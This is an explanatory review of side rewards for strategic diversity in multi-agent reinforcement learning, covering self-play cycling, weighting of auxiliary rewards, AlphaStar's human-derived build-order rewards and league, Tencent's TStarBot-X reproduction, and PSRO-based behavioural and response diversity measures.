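# Auxiliary rewards for diverse strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

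## Why competitive training narrows behaviour, and what a side reward adds

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, usually a game. Much of the best-known work is on competitive games such as chess, Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II, where programs have reached expert level or better largely by practising against copies of themselves.

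Competitive training tends to produce agents that play well but use few strategies. An agent may win almost all its training games with one strategy and have no alternative when an opponent learns to counter it. Researchers have tried to encourage more variety by adding a side reward, which gives the agent extra points during training for behaving unusually, on top of the points it earns for winning. Papers also call this an auxiliary, intrinsic or pseudo-reward. Its effect depends on how heavily it is weighted against winning and on how the designers define usual behaviour.

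### Learning by playing oneself

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and ends up in a new situation. The agent's policy, typically a neural network, gives the probability of each available action for each observation. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent receives over time. A strategy is the recognisable plan that a policy carries out, such as an early attack.

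A game is zero-sum if the players' rewards add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. An agent needs an opponent to learn such a game, and the easiest one to obtain is itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training against copies or past versions of oneself. In the simplest form, the opponent is always the latest version. Self-play is useful because the opponent improves as the learner does. Against a much weaker opponent, the learner wins nearly every game whatever it changes, and so learns little.

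Self-play also rests on an assumption, and Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, spell it out: an agent that beats its previous version must thereby beat all the earlier versions too. That holds in a transitive game, where each player has a rating and the difference in ratings settles the result. It fails in a non-transitive game, where strategies beat one another in a circle. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard case, with these payoffs for the player named on the left:

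| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a self-play agent that starts by always playing rock faces a copy of itself that does the same, so it learns to play paper. The copy then plays paper, so the agent learns scissors, and when the copy plays scissors, the agent returns to rock. Each step improves the agent against its current opponent, but after the full cycle it is no better than when it started.

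Three terms from game theory describe what went wrong. A *best response* is a policy that earns the most against a given opponent or mixture of opponents; paper is the best response to rock. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium has both players choosing each throw a third of the time, since any lean towards rock gives paper an edge. *Exploitability* measures how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a policy, compared with equilibrium play. A player who always throws rock loses 1 point a round to an opponent who has noticed. A player who flips a coin between rock and scissors loses half a point, because the best reply, rock, ties half the time and wins the other half. The even three-way mixture loses nothing. (Some papers add the figures for both players, so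 that a pair who always throw rock scores 2.)

In a game like this, self-play keeps computing best responses and never settles on the equilibrium. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, where players take turns and see everything. It can oscillate in games with hidden information, such as poker, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game between parametrised agents splits into a transitive part plus a cyclic part. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) sorts a game's strategies into clusters, using a cluster's rank to represent the transitive part and its size to represent the cyclic part.

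Fictitious self-play, a well-known remedy for cycling, trains the agent against a uniform mixture of all its past versions instead of only the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, once the past versions play rock, paper and scissors equally often, no strategy beats the mixture on average and the cycling stops. Zhang and colleagues describe a version with a parameter, δ, that sets how much of the history the agent trains against, from all of it (δ = 0) to only the latest version (δ = 1).

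An agent can be unexploitable and still fail to beat weak opponents or learn much of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability only breaks even on average, even against someone who always throws rock. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine adding a button to any game that forces a tie. Pressing it is then an equilibrium strategy, so an agent can reach equilibrium without learning any of the original game's strategies and counter-strategies.

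### Two ways to end up narrow

Cycling wastes training, but side rewards target narrow behaviour, a somewhat different problem that can arise even in a game with no cycles.

One cause is that once an agent finds a strategy that works, it tends not to learn any other that needs long practice before it works. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, their paper on the agent AlphaStar. Suppose a policy has learned to build ground units and handle them well in combat. If it tries aircraft, it will handle them badly and win less, so the learning algorithm pushes it back towards ground units. To discover that aircraft are good, it would need to hit on a precise sequence of thousands of actions that both builds them and uses them competently. Random variation will almost never produce that sequence,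 so the policy stays at a local optimum.

The other cause is the opponents. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* that self-play opponents lack diversity because they are all saved copies of the learner, produced by ordinary single-agent training. They say the result is "a limited strategy style". If no copy ever builds aircraft, an agent with no defence against aircraft is never punished for it, so training won't correct the weakness.

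These causes reinforce each other. Poor defence against aircraft should make aircraft worth using, but only for a player who can already fly them. Fictitious self-play does not solve this, because a mixture over the agent's past contains only what the agent has already done. In a population that has only ever played rock and paper, paper looks like the best throw. Balduzzi and colleagues note that no finite population can rule out this kind of mistake, because an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members have not been found.

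Competition can produce new behaviour without a bonus. The best-known example is the hide-and-seek study that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2019. Teams of simulated hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and teams of seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned anything for touching the boxes and ramps around them. Over very long training, the hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. The seekers then learned to ride on top of a box, exploiting a quirk of the simulated physics that the designers had not foreseen. Pressure from an improving opponent can therefore be enough to move an agent out of a local optimum. But these strategies appeared one after another, each in response to the last, which is different from having a set of players with different strategies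 at the same time.

### The side reward and its price

Nearly every method for widening the repertoire by a bonus has the same general form:

**training reward = game reward + λ × side reward**

The game reward comes from the game itself, for example +1 for a win. The side reward is larger the more unusual the behaviour is. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the side reward counts relative to the game reward. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training. A small λ may only break ties between equally good plans. With a large λ, the agent will give up wins to get more of the side reward.

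In the aircraft example, the bonus can help an agent leave the local optimum by making up for the games it loses while its new strategy is still weak. If the strategy improves enough, it wins enough games to be worth keeping without the bonus. However, an agent can also keep earning the bonus for an unusual strategy that never improves.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, measured how sensitive the outcome is to the side reward's weight in a small artificial game with both a transitive and a cyclic part. In one sweep, they trained populations with a single type of side reward at weights from 0.5 to 50. The exploitability of the final population, multiplied by 100, was 16.2 at the lowest weight, 14.1 at weight 1 and 15.6 at weight 10. At weight 50 it was 31.3, about twice as high, and varied widely between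 runs. At least in this game, then, a range of moderate weights worked well. In the main experiments on the same game, they reduced the weights to roughly 30 per cent of their starting value over fifty rounds of training. Jiang and colleagues cite the need for such careful tuning as a reason to avoid population-wide diversity terms altogether.

Why should a fixed λ be so awkward? Some made-up numbers help. Suppose that training could arrive at any of three policies:

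| Policy | Game reward | Side reward | Sum at λ = 0.6 | Sum at λ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard plan | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sound but rare plan | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Odd plan that mostly loses | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

No value of λ selects the sound but rare plan that the designer wants. The standard plan has the highest sum when λ is below 0.7, and the odd plan does when λ is above 0.7, so the agent ends up either strong or different, not both. If the rare plan's side reward were 0.40 instead of 0.20, any λ between 0.5 and about 0.83 would select it. But the designer does not know these numbers beforehand, and they change as the agent learns.

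Another approach is to set a minimum for the main reward instead of adding the side reward to it. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) makes a set of policies as diverse as possible, provided that each earns at least a share α of the best policy's reward. In the example above, α = 0.7 sets the minimum at 0.63, which rules out the odd plan. The sound but rare plan is then chosen because it has the highest side reward of those that remain. A lower α admits more policies and so allows more diversity.

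*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) turned this into a working training method. One policy in the set learns from the task reward alone, and its score is used to set the minimum score that counts as near-optimal. Every other policy has its own weighting between the task reward and a side reward for diversity. The algorithm shifts that weighting towards the task while the policy is below the minimum, and towards diversity once it is above. In an experiment with a simulated walking figure, the task reward was only for standing tall. The resulting policies included standing on both legs, standing on either leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, standing with legs spread, and stamping.

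A reward floor also helps with an instability that *DGPO* (2022) describes. Two policies may move towards the same good solution while the side reward pushes them apart, which makes training oscillate. If any reward above a target counts as good enough, both policies can settle near the solution, some distance apart.

A minimum score is easy to define for the walking figure because its task is fixed. In a competitive game, a policy's score depends on its opponents, so a policy can be near-optimal against current opponents and perform very badly against later ones. The minimum score in self-play therefore changes with the population of policies.

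### Unusual compared with what

Researchers rewarded difference before the idea was used in competitive games. In 2008 Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search, an evolutionary method that ignores the stated goal and selects candidates for behaving unlike earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that the target of such a search changes constantly, because whatever the search finds stops being novel. Later work on skill discovery, of which the best-known paper is by Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), also drops the task reward. An agent learns a collection of skills and is trained only to make them distinguishable from one another. The methods for games combined the reward for difference with the requirement to win.

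To pay for difference, a program has to measure it, and there are two quite different things to measure.

*Behavioural diversity* is difference in what policies do. Researchers usually compare policies by their occupancy measures. An occupancy measure is a table of how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, usually with later moments counting for less. Liu and colleagues use the fact that a policy and its occupancy measure determine each other, so comparing the measures loses no information about the policies. Rock-paper-scissors has one situation, so the occupancy measure is three numbers, the frequencies of the three throws. In larger games the full table is too big to write down, and programs use summaries. For the walking figure, Zahavy and colleagues average the positions and speeds of the joints, find the other policy in the set whose averages are closest,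 and reward movement away from it. In one version the reward shrinks as the gap grows, reaches zero at a distance the designer chooses, and beyond that pulls the policies back together.

*Response diversity* is how much policies differ in their results against the same opponents. Each row of the payoff table above is one policy's response profile, such as 0, −1, +1 for rock.

A difference in behaviour may have no effect on results, while a small difference may have a large one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player could throw scissors with the left hand or the right. The two throws are different behaviour with identical results, so a population gains nothing in play by containing both. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with a payoff table that lists scissors twice, which leaves the range of results the population can produce unchanged. Liu and colleagues mention a maze, where a slight difference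 in policy can make a huge difference in reward. If two agents behave alike except for one turn at a fork, their occupancy measures would look almost identical until the fork, but one of them never reaches the exit.

Balduzzi and colleagues say they have no interest in agents "that lose in new and surprising ways", but a side reward based on results can still favour such agents. Liu and colleagues score a new policy by the squared distance between its response profile and the nearest blend of the profiles already in the population. If the population already has rock, paper and scissors, any throw or mixture of throws is a blend of those and scores 0. A player who forfeits every round has the profile −1, −1, −1, which no blend can match, and scores 3, so the side reward alone would favour the forfeiter. Liu and colleagues report a milder form of this problem. From a bad starting point, the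 response term steers a policy towards worse results, so they train for game reward and behavioural difference first.

Both measures also need a reference distribution, which is the behaviour that the new policy is compared with. It may be the agent's own past, the other members of the population, or a collection of human games. Changing the reference can change which behaviour counts as unusual. For example, a StarCraft agent might have only ever built ground units, and might open every match with a manoeuvre that no human has tried. A bonus for departing from the agent's past would reward it for attacking with aircraft, which is ordinary in human play, but not for repeating the manoeuvre. A bonus for departing from human play would do the opposite.

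The references against which a bonus is measured also differ in how they change during training. An agent's own history grows, so the bonus for any one strategy eventually disappears and the agent has to try others to keep receiving it. Other agents in training change their behaviour, and two of them can take turns being the outlier. A fixed archive of human games doesn't change, so an agent that has found one inhuman habit can keep receiving the bonus for it indefinitely.

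Human games can also serve as a standard for the agent to stay close to. AlphaStar's training penalised the agent whenever its action probabilities departed from those of a policy fitted to human games. This penalty can preserve strategies that the agent would otherwise rarely use, even though it seems to be the opposite of a reward for unusual behaviour. For example, human players build aircraft, which an agent trained only by self-play may never learn to do.

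## StarCraft II: paying agents to follow varied human strategies

In StarCraft II, each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Players see only what their own units can see. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar chooses from roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so an agent that has mastered ground units is very unlikely to learn to use aircraft by chance. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October post about the finished system, adds that an agent can lose strategies it already has, because training concentrates on the ones that are easiest to improve.

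To supply the missing strategies, Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 per cent of players, then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Through imitation alone, the network ranked above 84 per cent of human players. It could build every unit in the game, and its play varied from one game to the next. Keeping that variety once the agents started training to win was harder than learning it from people.

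### The side reward, step by step

The program draws a human game at random and reduces it to a summary, which the paper calls z. One part of z is the build order, the first 20 buildings and units the human made, in sequence. The other part records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at any point in the game. The network receives z as an extra input, so one network can carry out many different plans.

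The agent then plays, and the program compares what it built with z. For the build order it uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Here is a made-up Protoss example, cut down to five items:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Pylon | Gateway | Assimilator | Cybernetics Core | Stargate |
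| Agent | Pylon | Gateway | Gateway | Assimilator | Cybernetics Core |

Deleting the agent's second Gateway and adding a Stargate at the end makes the sequences match, so the edit distance is 2. A slot-by-slot comparison would find three differences, because the extra Gateway pushes everything after it back by one place. The Stargate produces aircraft, and without one the agent can't reduce the distance to zero, however well its ground units are doing.

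For the other part of z, the program uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of entries that differ between two lists of equal length. If the human's game included a Stargate and Void Rays (a type of aircraft), and the agent's had neither but did have Stalkers (a ground unit), the distance is 3. The agent receives more reward when the distances are smaller, in addition to the +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

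Each side reward is active only 25 per cent of the time. Each also has its own value function, an estimate of future reward that the learning algorithm uses to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. An agent may follow its build order perfectly while losing the game, so the algorithm estimates the rewards for following the build order and for winning separately.

Training also penalizes the agent for moving away from the imitation-trained network. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they move apart. The side rewards depend on the plan as a whole, while the penalty applies to individual actions, including how the agent handles a unit in combat.

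The bonus grows as the agent's play gets closer to the human games, so it rewards behaviour that is unusual for the agent but ordinary for humans. Because z changes from game to game, the agent can't earn the full bonus with a single human strategy. It has to stay able to play many strategies, including ones it would have dropped if it were rewarded only for winning.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a large archive of human play and that choosing what to put in z took knowledge of StarCraft. The bonus also depends only on what z describes, so two games with the same buildings and units receive the same bonus even if the player attacks early in one and waits in the other.

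When AlphaStar played against people, it received no z and chose its own strategy. The side rewards therefore shaped which strategies it practised and faced in training, but did not dictate how it played in those matches.

### A league of opponents

Human data gives an agent strategies it would not find by itself, but it does not ensure that any opponent exploits the agent's weaknesses. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. The company's October post compares its solution to the way people practise. A player who wants to improve may ask a friend to train a particular strategy against them, with the aim of exposing the player's flaws rather than beating everyone.

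AlphaStar's league has main agents, which try to beat every opponent, and exploiters, which look for weaknesses in other agents. Every agent starts from the imitation-trained network and returns to it if it is reset. From time to time, each agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league as a future opponent.

| Role | Opponents | When it adds a copy | Reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main agent (3, one per race) | 35% self-play; 50% all stored players; 15% past main exploiters and stored players it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
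| Main exploiter (3) | The current main agents, plus their earlier versions as practice while it is winning under 20% of games | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time it adds a copy |
| League exploiter (6) | All stored players | On beating all stored players in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time |

Agents play more often against the stored players they find harder to beat. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p favours hard opponents more strongly. For example, if the agent beats three stored players in 90, 50 and 10 per cent of games and p = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The hardest opponent then gets about 76 per cent of these games and the easiest about 1 per cent. This weighting is especially important for strange strategies,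 because in the uniform mixture of fictitious self-play, a rare counter-strategy might turn up so seldom that the agent could ignore it and still do well on average.

Exploiters get no reward for being different. Apart from the z rewards, which go to the main agents, the three roles differ only in their opponents, when they store copies and how likely they are to reset. The resets encourage variety. After finding one weakness, an exploiter goes back to human-like play and starts searching again, by which time the main agent may have fixed that weakness.

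An earlier version of AlphaStar did give agents individual incentives, according to DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar*. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, while another had to beat a range of opponents by building more of a particular unit. That version played only Protoss, on one map, with looser limits on its view and speed of action, so comparing it with the later system can't isolate the effect of the unit incentives. The two versions also produced variety differently. In January, DeepMind drew agents from a mixture of the league's players, never using the same one twice, and the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz remarked on facing different strategies in almost every game. By October, a single network had to represent all of a race's strategies.

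The exploiters in the final league were varied. Vinyals and colleagues report that they moved rapidly through different combinations of units, unlike the main agents. Among the stored Protoss players, they counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 that involved only main agents. A cycle counted only if each player in it beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. The main agents mostly formed a ladder, with newer versions beating older ones. After 44 days of training the league held almost 900 players, so checking what each had learned would be a lot of work.

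### How much each part added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the components by training smaller versions of the system, with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and a fixed amount of training. They rated the resulting agents in Elo points, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. These are the results for human data, in a league of main agents only:

| Use of human data | Elo |
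| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation-trained network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for moving away from that network | 1,400 |
| The same, plus z and its side rewards | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was far weaker than StarCraft's own "very easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning from the imitation-trained start added only 84 points to imitation alone. Adding the penalty gained another 380, and adding z with its side rewards gained 140 more. By the paper's formula, a 140-point lead means winning about 59 per cent of games, a real but smaller improvement than the penalty's. Because the researchers added the parts in only one order, the table doesn't show how much z would have helped without the penalty.

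These figures measure strength and reflect variety only indirectly. The test opponents included agents that followed specific human strategies, along with early main agents and league exploiters from the full league. An agent with one good plan would do badly against this mix if several opponents could counter it, but the ratings don't measure how many strategies the agent used.

Adding exploiters also made the main agents stronger and the league as a whole less exploitable. The main agents' rating was 1,540 with main agents alone, 1,693 with main exploiters added, and 1,824 with league exploiters added as well. The researchers compared whole leagues by the expected result when each side plays its equilibrium mixture of agents, and that score rose from 6 per cent to 35 and then 62 per cent.

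Elo ratings can also hide an agent's weaknesses against particular opponents. An agent trained by plain self-play scored 1,519 against the test field, almost as much as the 1,540 of an agent that split its games between self-play and difficult past opponents. But the researchers also measured each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own earlier versions, averaged over training. This was 46 per cent for the self-play agent and 71 per cent for the other, which suggests that the self-play agent was much more likely to have forgotten how to beat opponents it could once beat.

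In one test, removing AlphaStar's cap on actions per minute unexpectedly lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,392. The researchers suggest that the faster agent may have spent its training refining its control of units in combat instead of learning diverse strategies. If so, a capability that makes one strategy more rewarding can be enough to narrow an agent's play.

### Unfamiliar strategies and human opponents

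As a more direct check, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 validation agents, each to follow one fixed z from a hand-picked set, such as a rush with photon cannons (defensive buildings used to attack) or early flying units. The main agents did not train against these agents but were tested against them throughout the league's training.

The figure caption for this result almost certainly has the two sides reversed. It says the graph plots the share of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games, and that the steady rise in this share shows robustness. But if validation agents were winning more often, the main agents would have been getting less robust. The caption also conflicts with the graph's axis, which is labelled "Validation strategies beaten", and with the main text, which reports that the main agents improved against the validation agents. If the caption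 is reversed, the main agents learned to beat a growing share of strategies they had not trained against, though humans already used all of those strategies.

Vinyals and colleagues cite the main exploiters' declining performance over time as a second sign of robustness. The main agents may have had fewer weaknesses left, or the exploiters, which kept restarting from imitation, may no longer have had time to catch up. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) lean towards the second explanation in *TStarBot-X*, and suggest that the computing power devoted to main exploiters could have been put to better use.

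On Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, the final agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of players. They played under anonymous accounts, and the researchers ended an earlier round of testing when people identified the agents after 50 games. Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit AlphaStar under repeated play. An opponent who meets an agent once, without knowing what it is, has little chance to learn how it plays.

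*TStarBots* (2018) reports that TStarBot1, a Tencent agent that predates AlphaStar, could beat all of StarCraft's built-in opponents but lost consistently once a human player figured out that it preferred a Zergling rush, an early attack with cheap, fast units. AlphaStar was a much better player, and there is no comparable test of it, but Komincz said that as a professional he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version.

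The recorded games also suggest that AlphaStar used a narrower range of strategies on the ladder than its training would lead one to expect. Han and colleagues found that in its games against humans, the Zerg agent built only four kinds of unit when it faced another Zerg player: Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. It used a few others against the other two races. The final Zerg agent won five of its six games against Zerg players, so this narrow range seems to have done it little harm, but six games are a small sample and the opponents had no reason to prepare for it. Training that rewards variety can make an agent robust to many strategies even if the agent itself mostly uses one.

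### When the league collapses

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar with far less computing power. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from them at about 1/30. They trained only Zerg against Zerg, on a single map, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents kept getting stronger, but in several attempts the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, the Zergling rush or a Roach push. The whole league produced few types of unit.

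Han and colleagues attribute this mainly to the resets. In AlphaStar's league, an exploiter reset to the imitation-trained agent could become competitive again within one training period. At Tencent's scale, a period with the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days. Shorter periods produced exploiters too weak to catch up with the main agent, which never reset, and the gap widened during training. Tencent's imitation-trained agent was also weaker, losing games to players in Platinum, one rank below the Diamond rank that AlphaStar's had reached. Han and colleagues used AlphaStar's rewards for following z, so those rewards apparently weren't enough to keep the main agent varied without strong exploiters.

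Han and colleagues first changed the exploiters. They retrained copies of the imitation network on six subsets of human games, each built around one unit or strategy, such as Mutalisks (aircraft) or an early attack with workers. Some exploiters started from these specialists, so they did not need to discover the strategy themselves. Others could continue from a stored exploiter that won 20 to 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, instead of resetting fully. The researchers call the combination diversified league training.

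The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how the specialists were rewarded. In one passage, they receive side rewards for matching human build orders and units, and in another, they receive only the reward for winning. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their variety came from side rewards and how much from their starting points.

Han and colleagues also gave the main agent six hand-written rules for critical moments, such as preparing a building that gives access to anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. After 42 days, they added a penalty, applied during the first four minutes of each game, for diverging from the agent's own version of about twelve hours earlier. They did this because Tencent's imitation network was weak enough that staying close to it held the main agent back, and the new reference would improve along with the agent. AlphaStar's imitation network was strong,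 so a fixed human reference had suited it.

In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units, buildings and upgrades than those in the AlphaStar-style league. The new league as a whole was only slightly stronger, but its main agents were clearly stronger, so the more varied opponents mainly helped the agents that had to play against them. The rules brought a small further gain, and the moving reference brought a large one.

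After 57 days, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four expert humans, losing once to a Grandmaster. Two of the four, who played 24 of the games, normally played other races. One evaluation from the Grandmasters praised its "diverse strategies across matches", but some of that diversity came from the set-up, because in half the games the researchers gave the agent a human plan drawn at random from its 25 best. The agent also adapted to its opponents, for example by building many Hydralisks, which can shoot at aircraft, against Mutalisks, though one of the hand-written rules steered it towards this response.

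### Later work

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* returns to the idea of giving exploiters individual goals. It reports that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league than AlphaStar's exploiters, which had no such goals. This fits Tencent's experience that guiding the exploiters' search helped.

More recent StarCraft II papers make more use of language. *TacticCraft* (2025) studies how to adapt an agent's tactics through natural-language instructions, and still uses build orders from human games to describe styles of play. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) tests language models as players and proposes a way for them to improve.

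The closest recent comparison comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players move armies across a grid and cannot see most of the map. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) found that pure self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. An agent given an added reward for building up a material advantage beat the self-play version in 71.9 per cent of games, but won only 29.8 per cent against a version trained with a population of opponents. So far these results look similar to AlphaStar's, on a smaller scale.

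*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka and Schmid, 2026), however, dropped imitation, the extra reward and the population, and its agent reached first place on a public leaderboard of more than 5,000 players. Evidently, narrow play in an early self-play agent can be a fault of the particular training set-up, which better training can fix without any reward for variety. The same approach may not work in StarCraft II. Generals.io has no aircraft or other separate unit types to master, so an agent has fewer skills that need long practice before they help it win games.

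## Rewarding novelty against a growing pool of opponents

AlphaStar's designers decided by hand which agents would search for weaknesses, whom they would play and when they would reset. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a more general method that uses game theory to choose the opponents. Much of the research on diversity rewards builds on PSRO because it keeps an explicit pool of policies to compare new ones with.

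### How the pool grows

In a two-player game, each player has a pool of policies, which may start with just one. PSRO then repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in one pool against every policy in the other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which a player's only choice is which policy to use, and solve it for a Nash equilibrium. The solution gives each player a mixture, such as one policy 30 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent.
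3. For each player, use reinforcement learning to train a best response to the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the pools and start again.

Suppose both pools for rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best response is paper. Once both pools hold rock and paper, the equilibrium of the game restricted to those two throws is always to play paper, and the best response is scissors. When the pools hold all three throws, the equilibrium is the even mixture. No strategy gains against that mixture, so training can stop, whereas self-play would have gone back to rock.

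In this game the pool ended up containing every strategy, which would be infeasible in a large game. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that for any rule that chooses the mixture from the payoff table alone, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. The table contains no information about strategies outside the pool, so a new policy may beat the current mixture and still do little to prepare the pool for other opponents.

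Each addition also takes a lot of computation. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), which uses PSRO as a comparison method, notes that the number of stored strategies grows throughout training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that existing methods often run for more than 100 rounds in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. They calculate that in a four-player game with ten policies per player and 1,000 games per combination, updating the table after one round takes about 3.4 million games. Training one best response usually takes around 10,000 games.

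Diversity rewards are meant to make each policy added to the pool more useful. They normally enter at step 3, as a bonus with weight λ added to the new policy's result against the opponent's mixture. The payoff table and its equilibrium still depend only on game results. A strange, weak policy can therefore enter the pool, but it gets no weight in the equilibrium if it doesn't help against the other pool. A bad bonus usually wastes a round of training. How much the choice of opponents matters depends on the game, and in chess it made little difference.

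### Paying for unfamiliar behaviour

In a 2021 paper, Liu and colleagues distinguished behavioural from response diversity and turned each into a reward for PSRO. The behavioural reward encourages a new policy to have an occupancy measure different from that of the current equilibrium mixture. In a game with one move, the program can compare action probabilities. In a larger game, it uses two neural networks to estimate how familiar the new policy's behaviour is.

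One of the networks has random weights that never change. Given a situation and the players' actions, it outputs arbitrary numbers. The program trains the other network to reproduce those numbers, using situations and actions from games between the two equilibrium mixtures. The trained network therefore becomes accurate only on play similar to those games. As the new policy learns, it receives a bonus equal to the size of the trained network's error. A large error suggests that the agent has moved away from the pool's usual play.

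An alternative is to train a classifier to distinguish the new policy's play from the pool's and reward the policy for being easy to identify. Liu and colleagues point out that such a classifier needs retraining whenever the new policy changes. The prediction network, by contrast, needs training only once per round.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that the behavioural reward compares the new policy only with the equilibrium mixture, not with every policy in the player's pool. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players' pools contain only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the training data contain no rock. Rock would then count as unfamiliar, and the agent could earn the reward by learning it again, even though it is already in the pool.

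### Paying for unfamiliar results

The response reward solves that problem. It rewards a new strategy for the squared distance between its payoff row and the nearest blend of all existing payoff rows, so a second copy of rock gets no reward.

There is no simple formula for the nearest blend, so Liu and colleagues maximize a lower bound on the distance instead. The program uses this bound to calculate whether a better or worse result against each opponent would move the new payoff row further from the existing blends. It then picks an opponent, favouring those with the largest effect, and trains the policy to do better or worse against that opponent, whichever increases the bound.

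The method can therefore deliberately train an agent to lose. This can be reasonable in a non-transitive game, where a useful policy may still lose to some opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, scissors loses to rock, but a pool without scissors is incomplete. It is difficult to distinguish such losses from those of a policy with no compensating strength.

Earlier measures also worked from the payoff table. Balduzzi and colleagues' rectified Nash method has policies concentrate on the opponents they can beat, to amplify their strengths instead of repairing their weaknesses. In 2021, Perez-Nieves and colleagues proposed a determinant-based measure that is high when the table's rows point in different directions and low when they are nearly the same.

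### What the rewards achieved

Liu and colleagues first tested their method on a game in which each player's only move is to choose one of 888 policies from AlphaStar's training, and a table gives the payoffs. Using the two rewards together gave the lowest exploitability of all the methods tested.

They give exact figures for the artificial game in which they also varied the weight of the side reward. Players choose points on a plane, and a good player needs to cover several separate regions. Lower numbers are better:

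| Method | Exploitability × 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Plain PSRO | 54.7 |
| Rectified Nash | 54.9 |
| Determinant-based measure | 13.2 |
| Pipeline PSRO, with no diversity reward | 13.2 |
| Pipeline PSRO with the response reward | 13.8 |
| Pipeline PSRO with the behavioural reward | 41.1 |
| Pipeline PSRO with both | 13.3 |

Pipeline PSRO, a variant designed to train several best responses in parallel, did as well without a diversity reward as with both, so these figures are no evidence that the rewards reduced exploitability. The behavioural reward alone made exploitability much worse. In a sweep labelled as varying its weight, lower weights brought exploitability down to about 14.6, so the harm probably came mostly from too high a weight. Even at lower weights, the reward did no better than having no diversity reward.

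Liu and colleagues argue that exploitability is the wrong test for a pool because it measures only the mixture that happens to be in equilibrium against the other player's pool, and the same policies in different proportions might be much safer. They propose *population effectivity*, the best result that any mixture of the pool's policies can guarantee against an opponent free to play anything. On this measure, the version with both rewards did lead. Against the strongest test opponents, it scored −12.18 (again multiplied by 100), compared with −12.51 for pipeline PSRO without a bonus. The difference was small, but larger than the variation between runs.

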